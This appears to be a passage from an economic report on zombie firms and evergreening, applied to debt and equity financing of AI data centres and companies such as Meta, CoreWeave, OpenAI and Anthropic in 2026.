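A hypothetical industry of ten firms shows how this happens. Any firm that grows by less than 2% a year counts as a zombie, and no firm affects any other. One year, demand falls and every firm's growth drops by one percentage point.

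| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the ten firms (%) | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 |
| Zombies | 1 firm, average 1.00 | 3 firms, average 0.67 |
| Healthy firms | 9 firms, average 3.22 | 7 firms, average 2.57 |
| Gap between the averages | 2.22 | 1.90 |

The zombie share rises from 10% to 30%, and the healthy firms' lead shrinks by about 0.3 points, because two firms that used to grow at 2% have dropped into the zombie group. They perform better than the one zombie already there, so they raise that group's average. Their departure also raises the healthy firms' average, but by less, because they were only two of the nine healthy firms. In the regression, this change in group membership looks like zombies holding back healthy firms.

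Giving each industry its own average for each year does not solve the problem. It removes the one-point fall that all ten firms share, but the regression still compares two groups whose membership has changed.

The size of this false effect depends on how performance is distributed among firms. Schivardi and colleagues prove that the gap always shrinks when performance follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and the cut-off for zombies is below the average. With a uniform distribution, where every level of performance is equally common, the gap doesn't change. With a Pareto distribution, where a few firms do vastly better than the rest, the gap widens, and the regression would understate any real harm. The researchers think the regression is more likely to show false harm than to understate real harm, partly because the worst firms close in a bad year, which raises the average performance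 of the remaining zombies.

### The Italian test

To avoid the problem, a researcher needs something that changes how many zombies survive without also changing how well firms are doing. In *Credit Misallocation During the European Financial Crisis* (2017), Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini used bank strength, measured as the share of credit that came from banks with thin capital in each industry in each Italian province from 2008 to 2013. Most banks had only a tiny part of their loans in any one industry or province, so a local slump was unlikely to have weakened them.

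These banks behaved much as the Japanese ones had. They cut credit to healthy firms by about 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points a year more than stronger banks did, but cut credit to zombies no more than stronger banks did. Zombies then grew faster in markets served by weak banks, with wage bills growing nearly four percentage points a year faster where all the banks were weak than where none were. The effect on healthy firms' wages, capital and sales was close to zero.

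The three economists also ran the usual regression on their Italian data and found harm to hiring similar to the Japanese estimate. The apparent harm to healthy firms disappeared only when they replaced the share of zombie firms in the regression with a measure of bank weakness, which is strong evidence that the usual method can give misleading results.

Healthy firms got through the crisis partly by spending their cash and raising money from shareholders, and few of them wanted to expand during a deep recession anyway. The survival of zombies also helped some other firms. Companies whose suppliers included many zombies with weak banks grew faster than similar companies, presumably because their supplies kept coming. Service firms, which depend on local customers, did better than manufacturers in areas with weak banks. Manufacturers in those areas had slower growth in wages and sales, so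 some firms were harmed even though the average effect was zero.

The harm is clearer in bankruptcies. If all the weak banks had been stronger, the failure rate of zombies would have been about 0.4 percentage points higher and that of healthy firms about 0.2 points lower. About 2% of healthy firms failed each year, so stronger banks would have prevented about a tenth of those failures. The healthy firms at risk were mostly the weaker ones. Schivardi and colleagues estimate that removing this misallocation would have added at most 0.1% a year to output, while output at the firms in their sample was falling by 3.7% a year.

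The Italian result may not apply in a boom. A zombie firm that holds on to workers does little harm when other firms aren't hiring. It could do more harm if healthy firms are short of the engineers, chips or electricity it uses, as AI companies often are. The Italian study can't measure this effect, but the congestion model suggests it, because the harm in that model comes from competition for scarce resources.

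### Which estimates hold up

By contrast, *When Losses Turn into Loans* (2018), a study of Portugal by Blattner, Farinha and Rebelo, found that weak banks hurt the growth and productivity of healthy firms, both by lending them less and by supporting zombie firms. According to Schivardi and colleagues, the study used a 2012 European order that made some banks raise more capital. It counted firms as weak if their banks were underreporting late payments, and used each industry's dependence on the affected banks to predict how many weak firms that industry would contain.

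This answers the main objection, because a firm's bad year does not by itself change which banks received the order. But banks that had lent heavily to builders, for example, may have been more likely to need capital, and the building industry may have been doing badly for other reasons. The Italian study is less exposed to this problem because it compares the same industry across provinces. Still, the Portuguese result is a good reason not to assume that Italy's near-zero effect holds generally.

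The ten-firm example depends on zombies being the worst performers, so the Japanese estimates are less vulnerable to it than those from later studies that define zombies by performance. Caballero and colleagues identified zombies by cheap credit. In Japanese manufacturing, profitable companies were only slightly less likely than unprofitable ones to count as zombies, although in construction and property the zombies were clearly weaker. Schivardi and colleagues reply that recessions weaken banks and so increase subsidised lending, so the zombie share still rises in bad years. That is a fair point, but the extra lending doesn't by itself sort firms by performance as in the ten-firm example.

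Other results suggest that the Japanese estimates contain some real harm. Caballero and colleagues ran a similar regression for investment by American companies between 1995 and 2004 and found no effect, so the method does not always produce one. In more recent American tests by Acharya and colleagues, harm appeared only when the definition of a zombie included cheap credit. If sorting by performance explained all of the apparent harm, the definitions without cheap credit should have shown it too.

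In Japan, healthy firms' productivity lead over zombies widened as zombies became more common, whereas the ten-firm arithmetic would make it narrow. This evidence is weak because the widening disappeared when the economists allowed for permanent differences between firms, but the effects on investment and hiring remained. Zombies probably did reduce healthy firms' investment in Japan, though the lower estimates of that effect are safer.

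This doubt applies more strongly to the OECD results and to the estimates of harm to healthy firms by Banerjee and Hofmann and by Albuquerque and Iyer, because all of them identify zombies by performance. Göbel and Tavares (2021), in *Zombie-Lending in the United States Prevalence versus Relevance*, measured how much new credit went to zombies instead of how many zombies there were. They found that zombies were not widespread among American listed companies, but that lending to them was associated with weaker growth at healthy firms, mainly small and medium-sized ones. The same doubt applies here, because they also define zombies by poor performance, and an industry in trouble may borrow more to cover its losses.

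The most cited estimate for whole economies comes from Banerjee and Hofmann. They predicted each country's zombie share from its mix of industries and the zombie share of each industry across all 14 countries, so that a slump in one country would not distort the result. They found that a one-percentage-point rise in the zombie share lowers the growth of total factor productivity by about 0.1 percentage points a year in the long run. A worldwide slump in one industry could still distort this estimate. For example, if the oil price falls, more oil companies become zombies everywhere, and productivity may suffer in countries with many oil companies even if the zombies do no damage.

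Banerjee and Hofmann then calculated that the rise in zombies since the late 1980s, about 10 percentage points, may have reduced annual productivity growth by a full point, half of the slowdown over the period. But their regression measures zombies by their share of assets, while the 10-point rise is in their share of the number of companies. Zombies held only 6% of listed companies' assets in 2017. Even if they had held none in the 1980s, the same calculation would give a loss of about 0.6 points, and their asset share actually rose by less than 6 points. The Italian estimate of at most 0.1% a year is probably too low to apply generally, because it covers a single recession and only the part of zombie lending that came from weak banks.

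## How lenders treat companies that build AI data centres

The largest technology companies are borrowing to build data centres because their spare cash is running out. They could sell new shares instead, but the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* points out that this is costly and shrinks existing owners' stakes. A loan also spreads the cost of a data centre over the years in which it earns money.

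Companies issued about $466 billion of AI-related debt in the first nine months of 2026, more than double the $216 billion they issued in all of 2025. Six of them (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX) accounted for about $254 billion. The figures are from the bank Morgan Stanley, as reported by 高 in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

### Who lends

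Banks organise most of the large loans but often sell them on to other investors. Bond buyers, such as pension and mutual funds, lend mainly to companies with good credit. Some lenders bundle loans or leases and sell claims on the payments, which is called securitisation. Private credit funds negotiate directly with the borrower and usually keep the loan until it matures. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the debt behind hyperscalers' extra capacity between 2025 and 2028 will include about $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion from ordinary corporate debt and $150 billion from securitisations and similar deals.

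The BIS economists found that private credit funds had lent over $200 billion to AI-related companies, including cloud and big-data firms. That was almost 8% of the funds' lending, up from less than 1%. On average, these borrowers paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 for borrowers in other industries, and the gap stayed insignificant after the economists adjusted for loan size and length.

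So private lenders were not subsidising AI companies relative to their other customers. But they treated them as ordinary borrowers, while shareholders were paying prices that only extraordinary profits would justify. The BIS economists conclude that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate the earnings. If lenders underestimate the risk, an ordinary interest rate is too low, and weak projects get built without anyone intending to protect them.

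### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta is building Hyperion, a data centre campus of about two gigawatts in Louisiana, and expects to open it in 2029. It sold 80% of the project to funds managed by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. The joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 through special purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to own one asset and borrow against it. Debt funds roughly 90% of the project, which is worth around $30 billion. The rating agency S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

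Lenders wanted decades of steady rent, but Meta did not want to commit to one site for that long while the technology was changing. They compromised on five consecutive four-year leases that run from 2029 to 2049, when the debt matures. Meta is the only tenant, and at each renewal it can give up part or all of the campus. The owners then try to sell whatever it gives up, and if the sale brings in less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference.

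Beignet's debt yields 6.58%, at least a percentage point more than Meta would have paid on its own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra interest at over $5 billion, which Meta pays through its rent. In return, Meta keeps the commitment off its balance sheet. American accounting rules do not require it to record the later leases or the guarantee, although it is certain to pay for one or the other. This protects its credit rating and its share price, which investors set as if Meta were a software company. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion in lease commitments by the hyperscalers, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets.

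The project will have only $1.12 for every $1 it owes lenders, according to an estimate by Van Nieuwerburgh cited in Schmedders (2026), *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*. Its income could therefore fall by about 11% before it no longer covered the payments. Schmedders finds this alarming, but the margin matters less than it seems as long as Meta can pay. If Meta gave up a tenth of the campus, the rent would fall, but the proceeds from selling that part and the guarantee would also repay some of the debt. A late opening or unexpectedly high running costs would be a bigger problem.

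The arrangement shields Meta's reported finances and protects lenders from a failure at Hyperion, but it does less to ensure that the campus goes to the company that values it most. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 2033 Beignet still owes $24 billion, the remaining rent is worth the same amount, and Meta has guaranteed a sale price of $24 billion. If the campus is worth $15 billion to Meta and $17 billion to another company, Meta should give it up. Leaving would cost Meta the $7 billion shortfall, while staying would cost it $9 billion, since it would pay $24 billion for something worth $15 billion. The guarantee makes Meta bear the whole loss either way, so it has good reason to leave. Its managers might still prefer to stay, because leaving would mean reporting the $7 billion loss at once, while staying would spread the larger loss over 16 years.

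Lenders have little reason to ask whether Hyperion itself is a good project, because they depend on Meta. Schmedders notes that when S&P turned negative on Meta, it also turned negative on the debt of Beignet and of Sopaipilla, a vehicle that had borrowed about $12.5 billion for a Meta campus in El Paso. Meta can't leave before 2033, so it will pay four years of rent even if it no longer needs the computing power.

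### Loans against chips and contracts

CoreWeave has no rich parent company, so lenders rely on its chips and customers. It pays for much of its equipment with delayed draw term loans, which let a borrower take the money in stages as it buys. For each loan, a CoreWeave subsidiary holds the chips and the customer contracts. Customers' payments go into an account from which the loan is paid first. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a blog's clause-by-clause reading of the agreements, found seven such loans. They made up about $17.6 billion of CoreWeave's $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September.

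The table shows the five oldest, using interest rates and March balances that CoreWeave (2026) gave in its first-quarter accounts.

| Loan | Matures | Effective interest | Owed, March 2026 | Owed, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | March 2028 | 15% | $1.4 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2.0 | August 2030 | 11% | $4.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 2.1 | March 2031 | 9% | $3.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
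| 3.0 | August 2030 | 9% | $1.7 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 4.0 | March 2032 | 7% | $1.3 billion | $4.6 billion |

No new loan cost more than the one before it, partly because the customers were better. Loan 4.0, for up to $8.5 billion, was the first chip-backed loan to get an investment-grade rating, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on it. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) valued the Meta contracts behind the loan at $19 billion or more. The lenders have almost no claim on the parent company if the subsidiary fails, so they depend on Meta paying for the computing power and CoreWeave delivering it.

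Lenders wanted more protection on the earlier loans. Loans 2.0 and 2.1 require CoreWeave to repay enough to keep expected contract income at 1.4 times the remaining payments, so income could fall by about 29% and still cover them. CoreWeave repaid $2.2 billion of loan 2.0 in the first nine months of 2026.

### What the chips will be worth

A chip can work perfectly and still lose most of its value. Suppose an old chip rents for $2 an hour and costs $0.50 an hour to run, for a profit of $1.50. A new model then does the same work for a third of the price. To compete, the old chip's owner has to charge about $0.67, which reduces the profit to $0.17. A two-thirds fall in rent has cut the profit by almost nine-tenths. Where electricity is scarce, the owner may scrap the old chip sooner, because a new one would earn more from the same power.

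People disagree about how soon this happens. When CoreWeave listed its shares in 2025, its accounts spread the cost of its chips over six years, and the large cloud companies use similar periods. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that two to three years was more realistic and that the cloud companies were overstating their profits. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, disagrees, and told investors in August 2026 that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago (Fortune, 2026). Those prices are good evidence against a very short useful life, but they reflect a shortage of computing power, so we can't infer from them what the same chips would earn in a glut.

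The number of years over which a company depreciates its chips affects whether it looks like a zombie. Suppose a neocloud buys $6 billion of chips, earns $1.6 billion a year from them before depreciation, and owes $0.4 billion a year in interest. If it depreciates the chips over six years, depreciation is $1 billion a year, operating profit is $0.6 billion, and interest coverage is 1.5. If it depreciates them over three years, depreciation is $2 billion a year and the company makes an operating loss of $0.4 billion, even though its cash flow is the same.

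In August 2026, CoreWeave took out loan 5.5, for up to $2.6 billion. The loan runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three. In earlier loans of this kind, the contracts lasted until the debt matured. CoreWeave (2026) said that lenders were showing confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips and accepting the risk that customers might not renew.

Suppose CoreWeave borrows $100 million under this loan and repays it evenly over five years. When the contracts end after three years, it still owes $40 million. Cape Fear Advisors found that the loan can cover at most 70% of the capital spending, so the equipment cost at least $143 million. If the equipment loses 30% of its value each year, it is worth $49 million after three years, enough to repay the lenders if sold. If it loses 40% a year, it is worth $31 million, which leaves them $9 million short.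 A sale would cover the debt as long as the annual loss stays below about 35%. Nvidia's promise to buy unsold CoreWeave capacity until 2032 also gives the lenders some protection.

Lenders charged for the risk. CoreWeave pays 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark on loan 5.5, compared with 2.25 points on the floating-rate part of the Meta-backed loan. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) noted that the 5.5-point spread was wider than on CoreWeave's other recent loans. The mismatch is also unusual for CoreWeave, whose contracts averaged five years at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

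### Signs of evergreening

Evergreening would leave traces in loan documents. Lenders might waive a covenant (a condition the borrower must keep, such as a minimum level of cash), extend the maturity, add unpaid interest to the debt, or make a new loan to repay their own old one. CoreWeave is the best place to look because it is listed and publishes its loan agreements. There are few such cases, and there is no evidence in any of them that lenders were rescuing a borrower that could not pay.

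On 31 December 2024, lenders granted a "limited waiver" on CoreWeave's loan 2.0, the $7.5 billion loan they had agreed that May. A later amendment, available on Boardroom Alpha, lists the waiver without giving a reason. CoreWeave has since been repaying the loan quickly, so the waiver doesn't look like the start of a rescue.

In November 2025, a group of banks led by JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and MUFG raised CoreWeave's general credit line from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion and extended it from May 2028 to November 2029 (CoreWeave, 2025). Lenders often do this for growing companies, and the line still had two and a half years left when they extended it.

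The closest thing to forbearance came a few weeks later, after a data centre ran late and CoreWeave had to reschedule a customer's contract (Fortune, 2025). On 31 December 2025, lenders on loan 3.0 lowered the minimum cash balance and postponed tests of whether income covered the payments. Without the change, a builder's delay could have put the loan in default. CoreWeave began repaying the loan in April 2026 and has made monthly payments since, which suggests the lenders were right to treat the problem as temporary.

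Paying interest with new debt is a traditional warning sign, but IFR's *North America Private Debt Loan* describes private lenders using this option in 2024 to attract fast-growing technology companies. CoreWeave has one loan that appears to work this way, which makes up about 1% of its debt. The amount it owes the investment firm Magnetar grew from $273 million to $281 million in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly three months' interest at the loan's 12% rate. If Magnetar agreed to this at the outset, it is an expensive feature of the loan rather than a concession to CoreWeave.

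Blackstone, which led the 2024 loan with Magnetar, also anchored the 2026 loan backed by Meta. The 2026 loan pays for new equipment for a different contract and does not replace the old loan. Lenders have also tightened some terms. In September 2025, the lenders behind loan 2.1 added a clause that keeps CoreWeave's repayments at the agreed level even if a customer later shortens or reprices its contract, unless the lenders consent.

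This record is only partly reassuring, because most of the tests are still to come. The first test of whether income covers payments on the Meta-backed loan is due around the middle of 2027, according to a CoreWeave filing on financialreports.eu. Repayments on loan 5.5 begin in February 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's debt due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11 billion. Private companies such as Crusoe, another neocloud, publish far less, so any evergreening there would be harder to see.

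New investors can also keep a company going, even if its existing lenders are not lenient. In the same quarter, CoreWeave's three oldest chip-backed loans fell by $1.1 billion, while the parent company took on $8.1 billion of new debt, including $2.7 billion of credit from suppliers. The subsidiaries pay their lenders out of customer income, but the parent needs cash for its bonds, its overheads and the share of equipment that the loans don't cover. New borrowing provided much of that cash in 2026, which can continue only while investors are willing to lend.

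### The autumn of 2026

In the autumn, some lenders stopped lending to these companies. Morgan Stanley found that the AI-related debt issued worldwide fell about 80%, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. AI companies issued no investment-grade bonds in the American market in September.

Morgan Stanley called September's slowdown in AI borrowing a pause. Companies had borrowed heavily earlier in the year, permits and power were holding up new data centres, and rising interest rates were forcing some projects to renegotiate their terms. The bank arranges this kind of debt, including CoreWeave's, so it has an interest in an optimistic reading, but later figures support it. Ehsan (2026), in *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record*, reported that corporate bond sales had broken their pandemic-era record by late October, mainly because of AI borrowing. EconoTimes'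 *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) estimated AI-related borrowing at $599 billion for the year to late November. If that count is comparable with Morgan Stanley's, companies raised about $133 billion in October and November, a monthly rate nearly three times September's.

Weaker borrowers had a harder time. In June, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) had described a rapid improvement in the terms on bonds that another company, Applied Digital, had issued for a CoreWeave data centre. By mid-October, CoreWeave's own unsecured notes due in 2032 were trading at 80 cents on the dollar or less and yielding 15%, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek report cited in *Who's Really Paying for the AI Boom?* (Thoelcke, 2026).

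Such a yield shows roughly what new buyers would demand, but it does not raise the interest CoreWeave pays on bonds it has already sold. A bond that pays $10 a year, with $100 due in six years, yields about 15% to someone who buys it for $80, but the company still pays $10 a year. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites a New York Times report that bond prices implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would miss its obligations. That figure probably overstates the risk investors expected, because they also want extra return for taking it. CoreWeave's chief executive called the price moves irrational.

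Lenders with a claim on specific chips and contracts kept lending. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reported that in early December CoreWeave set terms on a six-year, $4.3 billion loan for equipment that will serve Meta. The expected interest rate was about half the yield on its unsecured bonds. Lenders were treating this project as a good risk but the company as a whole as a poor one, so they were not propping up everything it does.

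Other projects found it harder to borrow. Banks including Santander and Jefferies struggled to resell a loan of about $18 billion for Oracle's data centre in New Mexico. The loan was quoted at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar in September, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI債務市場急凍* (吳, 2026), which attributed the difficulty to construction delays, doubts about the power supply and Oracle's growing debts. S&P had cut Oracle's rating in July to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. The bond manager Pimco had bought about $18 billion of Hyperion's debt and $10 billion of debt for an Oracle data centre. By late October it had sold about half of each, Schmedders writes.

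Parekh cites a Financial Times report that developers or authorities had delayed, withdrawn or blocked at least 47 large American data centres in 2026. Public opposition and a lack of electricity caused many of these problems, so lenders' decisions explain only some of them, but weak projects can evidently still fail before construction.

### Which lenders might protect a weak project

The lenders to AI data centres differ a good deal on the main conditions that favour evergreening.

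| Lender | Would a large AI loss threaten it? | Can it postpone the loss? | Other ties to the borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Probably not | Sometimes, if it keeps the loan | Fees from arranging later deals |
| Bond buyer | Rarely | Hardly, because bonds have market prices | Few |
| Investor in a securitisation | Rarely, unless it holds the riskiest part | Hardly, because set rules govern payments | Few |
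| Private credit fund | Only if it has lent heavily to AI | Yes | Often earlier loans, sometimes shares |

Bond buyers are the least likely to evergreen. Pimco could sell, and hundreds of scattered bondholders would find it hard to agree on easier terms. Securitisation could fund bad projects at the start. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early evidence that some lenders make data-centre loans in order to sell them on, which gives them less reason to check the project carefully. But once the original lender has sold a loan, it has no reason to rescue the project later.

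Large banks have little need to hide losses of this size, and American banks cut lending to distressed oil companies after oil prices fell in 2014. The risk that a bank will keep lending to a weak company is greatest when the bank planned to sell a loan but could not. A bank holding $2 billion of Oracle's loan would lose about $200 million by selling at 90 cents on the dollar. If it waits, it will have an existing loan to protect.

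Private credit funds come closest to meeting the conditions for evergreening. They hold loans to maturity, renegotiate easily and lock in their investors' money for roughly four to eight years, so nobody can force a quick sale. Their managers estimate the value of the loans and may be raising money for the next fund at the same time. After the oil shock, nonbank lenders were also more willing than banks to lend to distressed American companies. When CoreWeave listed, Magnetar was both a lender to it and a large shareholder, the kind of double stake that encouraged Japanese banks to support weak customers. However, the BIS economists found that AI-related loans make up only about 5% of the average fund's lending, so most funds could admit a loss and survive.

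Lenders with chips as collateral gain by acting quickly while the chips are still valuable, but have less reason to hurry once most of that value is gone. In the loan 5.5 example, where the equipment loses 30% of its value a year, lenders who seized the chips when the contracts ended would recover their $40 million in full. A year later the same chips would be worth only $34 million. But if the chips had already fallen to, say, $10 million, lenders would recover little by seizing them, so they would lose little by extending the loan in the hope of new customers. From 2029, when the three-year contracts behind loan 5.5 begin to run out, CoreWeave's lenders could have to decide whether to seize the chips or extend the loan.

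## How shareholders and parent companies fund AI losses

Lenders learn that a borrower is in trouble when it misses a payment, but shareholders get no such signal because the company doesn't owe them payments on fixed dates. It can lose money for years as long as investors keep buying new shares. The lower the price they pay, the more of the company its existing owners give up to fund each year of losses.

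An AI startup that loses $500 million a year could cover one year's loss by selling investors about 2.4% of the company (0.5 ÷ 20.5) if they valued it at $20 billion before the new money. If they valued it at $2 billion, it would have to sell 20% (0.5 ÷ 2.5). After five such years at the same valuation, the original owners would have given up about 12% of the company in the first case and 67% in the second.

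The two startups could have the same product, staff and bills. The one with the high valuation can pay its bills by selling shares, much as it could with profit, but only while investors stay hopeful. If its valuation drops from $20 billion to $2 billion, it has to sell a stake eight times as large to cover the same loss, and valuations tend to drop after a business has disappointed.

### Bets that usually fail

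A company that loses money and then fails may still have been a good investment. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and has a 2% chance of being worth $100 billion. Its expected value is $2 billion, twice its cost, even though it will probably fail. An investor who backs 50 independent projects like this spends $50 billion and can expect one success on average, but there is still a 36% chance that all of them fail.

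A high failure rate among AI startups is therefore weak evidence of misallocation. How soon investors stop funding the failures matters more. Suppose the first $200 million of the project pays for a trial. Four times out of five, the trial shows that the project is hopeless, and otherwise it raises the chance of success to 10%. If investors stop the hopeless projects, their expected gain is 0.2 × ($10 billion − $0.8 billion) − $0.2 billion, or $1.64 billion. If they fund every project to the end, it is only $1 billion. The investment is worthwhile either way, but continuing to fund hopeless projects wastes an average of $640 million per project started.

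### Why startups close late

Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, largely decide for themselves what those stakes are worth between funding rounds. Wang and Chen's review of whether AI is in a financial bubble, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), notes that the terms of private share sales are often opaque, so outsiders can't easily compare headline valuations. These valuations also affect staff pay, fundraising and the collateral for loans.

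Suppose a fund owns 20% of a startup whose last round valued it at $500 million, so the fund records its stake at $100 million. The startup is running out of cash, and closing it would return $5 million to the fund. The fund could instead finance a bridge round by putting in $10 million through a convertible note, which turns into shares at a price set in the next round. If the note has a 10% chance of returning $80 million and otherwise returns nothing, its expected return is $8 million. The fund would expect to lose $2 million on the note and would give up the $5 million from closure, leaving it $7 million worse off. But the note sets no new share price, so the manager has an excuse to keep valuing the stake at close to $100 million while asking investors for money for the next fund.

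This resembles a weak bank postponing a loss, but venture funds face different pressures. They have no minimum capital requirement to meet. They also earn most of their returns from a few big successes, and money that props up a poor startup can't go into a good one. Many managers therefore abandon weak companies quickly.

Share terms can also hide a fall in value. Late investors often get a liquidation preference, which is the right to take their money back before other shareholders get anything. Suppose an investor with this protection pays $100 million for 10% of a startup, giving it a headline valuation of $1 billion. If the startup is equally likely to sell for $1 billion or $200 million, the investor gets $100 million back either way, from the 10% stake in the first case and from the preference in the second. But the company is worth only $600 million on average.

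The preference also divides the shareholders over whether to sell. If a buyer offers $110 million, the protected investor recovers its full $100 million and the other owners share the remaining $10 million. The investor would accept, but the founders, like the owners of a nearly insolvent bank, would lose little by refusing and hoping for a better year.

Large technology companies sometimes hire a startup's best people and license its technology without buying the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired a co-founder and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a chatbot maker, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence. Inflection continued under a new chief executive, selling AI to businesses. Deals like this move workers to a new employer, which is the main benefit of a closure when a startup has few assets besides its staff, but the startup isn't counted as a closure.

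Such deals do not always involve weak companies. In July 2025, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, the maker of a popular AI coding tool, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf within days.

### How many AI startups have stalled

The Epoch Times' *‘Zombie’ AI Startups* (2026) reported in February that there was no accepted count of American AI zombie companies. It quoted a figure of 574 "venture capital zombies", but that figure is not specific to AI, and the article does not make clear whether it counts startups or the funds that back them. It also quoted the consultancy Kearney's count of 2,370 zombie companies worldwide in 2024, which is not specific to AI either.

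The article relies on the opinions of people in the business to argue that the boom is keeping weak AI startups alive. Joseph Favorito, who runs a wealth management firm, argued that AI's large share of venture funding had extended the lives of companies that would normally have failed quickly. Brayan Londono, a startup founder and former venture capital analyst, said that free credits from cloud companies had hidden startups' weaknesses. Both claims are plausible, but neither is supported by data on how long weak startups last now compared with before the boom.

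Lenders can force a startup to close suddenly. Builder.ai, a London company that promised to make building apps largely automatic, had raised more than $450 million from backers including Microsoft. It became insolvent in May 2025 after a lender seized $37 million from its accounts. A startup funded only by shareholders has no lender that can seize its cash, so it can keep operating until the money runs out or its owners give up.

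### OpenAI

OpenAI is much harder to judge because its revenue and losses are both growing. The table uses figures that OpenAI gave investors. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) and *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) relayed them from American newspapers and news agencies. The costs are calculated by subtraction.

| 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
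| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating costs | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell by more than a quarter, but its costs rose by $4.1 billion while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue therefore came with about $1.24 of extra cost, and OpenAI would never make a profit if it kept growing on those terms. The figures don't show how much of the extra cost went on serving customers and how much on developing new models. OpenAI could cut spending on new models, though it might then fall behind its rivals.

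The adjusted loss also leaves out share-based pay, which reached $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Paying staff in shares is another way a company can use a high valuation to cover its costs. An operating loss also differs from cash spent, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much money OpenAI needs to raise.

At the end of September, OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects its recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) notes that this was $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month earlier, and that people took the gap as a sign of a weak business. The gap is partly due to different ways of counting sales that cloud companies make on an AI company's behalf. Anthropic counts their full value, while OpenAI counts only its own share. The higher figure had used the full value, according to *OpenAI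 annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, 2026). More worryingly, Fortune reported in December that annualised revenue had hardly moved in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

For now, OpenAI can fund its losses without diluting its owners much. The company is completing a funding round that values it at $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and has put off a stock market listing until 2027. If its adjusted loss stayed at the third-quarter level for a year, it would total $43.6 billion, which OpenAI could cover by selling about 3.4% of the company at that valuation. At a valuation of $250 billion, it would have to sell about 15%. The first part of the new round raised $11 billion, enough to cover the adjusted loss for about one quarter.

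By a rough calculation, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow about 52% a year for five years to justify a valuation of $1.25 trillion today. This assumes that investors want a return of 10% a year and expect the company to be worth 20 times its annual profit in 2031. It would then have to be worth about $2 trillion, with a profit of $100 billion. If it kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need revenue of $400 billion, eight times the current annualised figure. Selling new shares along the way would further raise the revenue it needs.

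If revenue reached only $200 billion, OpenAI would be worth about $620 billion today by the same calculation. Investors who had bought shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation would lose about half their money, but the company would still be well worth continuing. OpenAI could therefore be overpriced without being a weak project. It would be weak only if closing it now would recover more than carrying on.

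OpenAI's growth is decent evidence that it is not an unproductive firm. Its president, Greg Brockman, says sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half of revenue. Investors' willingness to keep investing is weaker evidence, partly because some of them also sell OpenAI its chips and computing power.

### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic has raised even more from shareholders. On 19 November 2026 it completed the largest stock market listing in history. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, which raised that value to about $1.75 trillion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling only about 5.4% of the company, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading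 debut after record IPO* (2026).

Some of the next buyers of Anthropic's shares will be funds that track the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, which have to buy whatever they think of the price. Anthropic joins the index on 21 December, just over a month after listing. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) noted that the same fast-track rules had helped the rocket company SpaceX earlier in the year. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) put the assets of products that track the index at more than $800 billion. Parekh cites a higher JPMorgan estimate of more than $12 billion in purchases. By contrast, Terzo's *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)* (2026) explained that a rule of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, could keep Anthropic out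 for at least a year.

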